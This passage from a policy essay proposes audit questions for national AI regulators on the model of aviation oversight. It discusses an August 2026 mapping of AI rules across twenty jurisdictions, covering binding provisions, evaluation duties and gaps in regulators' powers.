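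| 2. Do national rules require developers to test for dangerous abilities, and has the state declared all its differences from the common standard? | Specific regulations | The rules, and a recent comparison with the standard |
| 3. Can the regulator's staff repeat a developer's main safety test without its help? | Qualified staff | Training records and the results of a repeated test |
| 4. Did the regulator carry out its planned inspections of developers and their auditors last year? | Surveillance | The inspection plan and finished reports |
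| 5. After the last serious incident, did the regulator make sure that the company corrected the cause on time? | Resolution of safety issues | The incident report, the regulator's orders and proof of the correction |

Regulators would probably find question 3 the hardest to satisfy, because they compete with AI companies for the same people. The answer to question 4 is easy to verify, but the auditors would also have to read some of the reports to see whether the inspections found anything. For question 5, the auditors should follow one case from start to finish, because ICAO has found the area it covers to be the weakest part of aviation oversight.

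Several questions would not apply to a country without a large developer. Its regulator would have no developer to inspect but would still need to deal with harm from foreign models. If auditors left out those questions and calculated a percentage from the rest, the country could get a high score for answering a few easy ones. Reporting the answers separately would be better than ranking the country against the United States or China.

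The larger problem is that question 2 assumes a common standard. The mapping of August 2026 looked for such a standard across twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that do not host a frontier developer. It covered rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas and eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one provision in each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

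Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, so all of them would fail the first half of question 2. Most would also struggle with question 1, since almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on the results. The rules can also differ in what they cover. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and prohibitions addressed a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities. An auditor comparing two countries might find a ban on fake intimate images in one and a duty to test for weapons knowledge in the other.

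Some of these gaps may close soon. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. But auditors could not count these drafts until they became law.

Governments could begin with the questions about legal powers, staff and inspections, which do not depend on an agreed test for models. In the EU, auditors would have to visit Brussels as well as national capitals, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 regulation calls for the office to have enough technical staff, and auditors could check whether it does. In the United States, which the mapping leaves out, the six companies' promise to hire auditors would not satisfy question 1, because a voluntary accord does not give a regulator the legal power to stop a release.
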